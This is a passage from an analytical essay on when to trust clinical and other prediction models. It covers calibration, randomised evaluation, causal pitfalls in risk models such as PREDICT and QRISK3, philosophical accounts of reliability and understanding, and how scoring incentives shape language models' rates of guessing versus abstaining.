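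Calibration is another common measure. A model is calibrated if its predicted rates match the observed rates, so that half of the patients with a predicted survival of 50% survive. Checking calibration would reveal a change in the radiotherapy example, because only 30% of the patients with fast-growing tumours now survive. But it would also detect a change in the heart drug example, where the high-risk group now has a 15% rate of heart attacks instead of the predicted 30%.

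van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where the treatment has no effect. A model that improves treatment must therefore make some of its own predictions wrong. They recommend a trial in which some doctors, chosen at random, have access to the model and others don't. The trial then compares what happens to the two sets of patients, however accurate the predictions turn out to be.

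### Results from systems in use

Few clinical AI systems have been tested this way. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and that researchers had evaluated only three by outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The other devices may work well, but their authorisation doesn't establish that patients are better off.

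The latest results are mixed. One system automatically calls a hospital's rapid response team to patients who may be getting worse. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) reports more call-outs and fewer deaths with the automatic alerts. This is encouraging, but other changes in the hospital, such as better staffing, could also explain the association. If the alerts did save lives, the model's measured accuracy may have fallen, as in the heart drug example.

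*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Kim, 2026) describes medical workers in Nairobi using an AI tool to check their work. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Shows No Benefit Over Standard Care* (Pkhakadze, 2026) discusses what appears to be the same study and concludes that a capable AI system doesn't necessarily benefit patients. The tool's advice may still have been right. Staff might have ignored good advice, or the advice might have concerned illnesses from which most patients recover anyway, and a more accurate model would solve neither problem.

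### Four uses of an output

Whether to trust an output depends on how it will be used. The same pneumonia model could be reliable for estimating how many beds a hospital needs but dangerous for deciding which patients to admit.

| Use | Does it require causal knowledge? | What check can stand in for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction in unchanged conditions | No | Tests on new cases from the same setting |
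| Prediction after a shift | Not always, though it can help | External validation in the new conditions, with abstention on unfamiliar cases |
| Advice on what to do | Yes, about the effects of the action | A randomised trial, with abstention where the effect is not identifiable |
| Explanation | Yes, about how the outcome came about | Usually none, though a formal proof can settle a mathematical question |

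A hospital can safely use the asthma pattern to predict how many of next month's pneumonia patients will die, provided it keeps treating patients with asthma as before and makes sure the predictions themselves don't change treatment. It also needs to test the model on recent patients who weren't in the training data, and to check calibration as well as AUC, because a model that doubled everyone's predicted risk would have the same AUC but predict twice as many deaths.

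As the barometer example showed, causal knowledge isn't always necessary for predicting well after conditions shift, and it isn't always enough. External validation (testing a model on data from somewhere it wasn't trained) is therefore more informative than knowing how the model works. The result applies to places that resemble the test site, so success in Indiana would not have guaranteed success in Nairobi.

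A model can also decline to make a prediction for cases unlike those in its training data, but this works only if it can detect them. The pneumonia network could have classed an Indiana X-ray as ordinary because the lungs looked like any others, and still relied on irrelevant details of the image.

When a model is used to advise on treatment, a prediction that is accurate for people who received the treatment can be badly wrong about the effect of giving it. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with PREDICT, a model based on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes medication for high blood pressure, PREDICT gives a 15% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 11%.

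This doesn't mean she should stop taking the medication. People who take it have usually had high blood pressure, which raises their risk, and the model doesn't include that earlier diagnosis. Fitting a separate model to people who don't take the medication wouldn't help. It would again give a risk of about 11%, because those people were healthier to begin with.

Leaving treatment out of the model causes a different problem. Doctors in the United Kingdom use a model called QRISK3 to help decide who should take statins, which lower cholesterol. Its developers did not account for people in the data who started taking statins during the ten years that the predictions cover. A patient may therefore have a low predicted risk because similar patients later took statins, and the doctor may decide against prescribing statins because the predicted risk is low.

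A doctor needs to know a patient's risk with and without a drug, though one of the two is sometimes enough. For example, a patient whose risk without treatment is very low may not need the drug, however well it works. But even the risk without treatment is a prediction about an intervention, and estimating it from records requires adjusting for the reasons why some patients received the drug. Van Geloven and colleagues describe randomised trials as the only setting in which purely predictive methods may give both risks without such adjustment. However, trials are often small and exclude many of the patients a doctor will see.

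A trial can also test the model's advice directly, as van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend. If patients do better when their doctors have the model, the hospital has good reason to use it, even if nobody knows how it works or whether it represents any causes. The hospital still needs causal knowledge, but it may need only the one fact the trial supplies, which is the effect of giving doctors the model. That effect may change if doctors begin to use the model differently or a new treatment appears.

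Where there is no trial and the effect is not identifiable, the model should abstain. Researchers don't always respect this limit. van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 included only treated patients, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide which new patients should receive the treatment.

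Someone who asks why a model gave a patient a low risk may want to know how the model reached its answer or why the patient is likely to survive. A readable model can show exactly how it reached its answer, which is that the patient has asthma and asthma lowers the score. That would be misleading as an explanation of why the patient is likely to survive, because the actual reason is intensive care.

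A similar confusion arose during the COVID-19 pandemic. A model based on the records of more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom associated smoking with a lower risk of dying from the disease. One likely reason is that the model also included lung disease, which smoking causes, and this hid part of smoking's harm. The researchers had warned against a causal interpretation, but according to van Geloven and colleagues, policymakers at first took the result to mean that smoking protected people from the disease. France almost left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

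A randomised trial can show that a drug works without showing how, and it usually can't establish whether the drug saved a particular patient. A computer-checked proof can replace trust in the model when the question is purely mathematical. In medicine, such a proof could confirm that a dosing rule never exceeds a safe level according to certain equations, but not that the equations describe the patient.

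### Reliability and understanding

Two philosophical accounts disagree less than they first appear to, because one is about trust and the other about understanding. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek present the account of trust in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They defend a form of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and apply it to computer simulations too complicated for anyone to follow step by step. They argue that people may trust a simulation's results if the process gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence for this can include checks of the program against known solutions and real data, tests of whether the results survive changes in the assumptions, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert judgement.

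On this view, a doctor doesn't need to understand a neural network to trust it. That seems right for many purposes. Patients reasonably take drugs whose mechanism nobody knows if trials have shown that they work.

It is hard to decide what the process has to be reliable at. The radiotherapy model ranked patients by survival very accurately, and its accuracy improved as its use did more harm. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* points out that some predictions come true only because somebody made them, so a history of accuracy may not be enough reason to trust a predictor whose success nobody can explain.

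This objection applies to using accuracy as the measure of reliability, not to reliabilism itself. The radiotherapy model is plainly unreliable if we judge it by how many patients survive when treated as it suggests. Durán and Formanek also count expert judgement as evidence, and medical knowledge made the asthma rule look suspicious.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it models, limits how well the model helps people understand that phenomenon more than the model's complexity does. Her examples include a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. Doctors already have plenty of evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the network can add to their understanding even if they can't trace its calculations. She contrasts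 it with a network that guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, where there was little evidence for any explanation of how the two might be related.

The pneumonia study supports half of her argument. Researchers could inspect every part of the readable models, which helped them find the problem with the asthma rule, but they could explain the rule only if they knew how hospitals treated patients with asthma.

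The X-ray networks are harder to reconcile with her view. There is excellent evidence that pneumonia changes how the lungs look on an X-ray, but one network still used signs of which hospital the X-ray came from. Trusting a network therefore requires evidence that it responds to the disease, as well as evidence about the disease itself. Testing the network at other hospitals provides some of this evidence, and so does altering parts of an image to see whether the output changes.

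### From "it is regression" to "do not trust it"

Fokoué cites the failures of the COVID-19 networks in support of a theorem about prediction in changing conditions. According to the theorem, a predictor that uses a spurious feature will do badly in at least one possible environment, while one that uses only causal features will do as well as possible in all of them. The claim about causal features assumes that the link from those features to the outcome never changes.

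Even if the theorem's assumptions hold, it concerns the worst environment that could occur, while a hospital wants to know about its current one. A model that would fail if hospitals stopped giving intensive care to patients with asthma still forecasts well while that care continues.

The inference also fails for advice, where it looks strongest. A network trained on hospital records could be badly misleading about a drug, while the same network, trained with the same loss on data from a large randomised trial, could be a sound basis for prescribing it. Training is regression in both cases, so regression can't be what makes the first network untrustworthy.

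A more modest version of the argument holds. Because training optimizes only how closely a model fits the data, low error on similar data is not evidence that the model will give good advice or work elsewhere. This is a reason to withhold trust in those uses until there is further evidence, but it doesn't imply that such evidence will never arrive.

Fokoué attributes language models' confident falsehoods to their training objective, which he says leaves them unable to tell associations that reflect how the world works from accidental ones. If the objective were the whole explanation, models trained on the same objective should have roughly similar problems.

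Language models do not always decline to answer when they don't know the correct answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures, among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, how often it guessed instead of declining. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

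The difference is large enough to matter to a user. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One also guesses on 59% of the other 40 and gets about 24 wrong, so 72% of the answers it gives are right. The other guesses on only 4% of them and gets one or two wrong, so about 97% of its answers are right.

All these models learned to predict text before any further training, so that shared principle can't account for a fifteenfold difference. Later training with rewards is one possible cause. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and declining earns nothing, a model that is right with probability p does better by answering only when

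p > c / (1 + c)

With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing always raises the expected score. With a penalty of 3 points, it does so only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Two companies could therefore start with the same network and end up with very different guessing rates. We can't tell from the published rates whether this happened, since the models also differ in size, training data and settings.

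A low guessing rate isn't enough for trust either. A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of 0% and be useless. A habit of abstaining also may not carry over from one kind of question to another. GPT-6 Astra was very good at abstaining in the causal reasoning exam by Leban and colleagues, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest guessing rate of the four models on factual questions.
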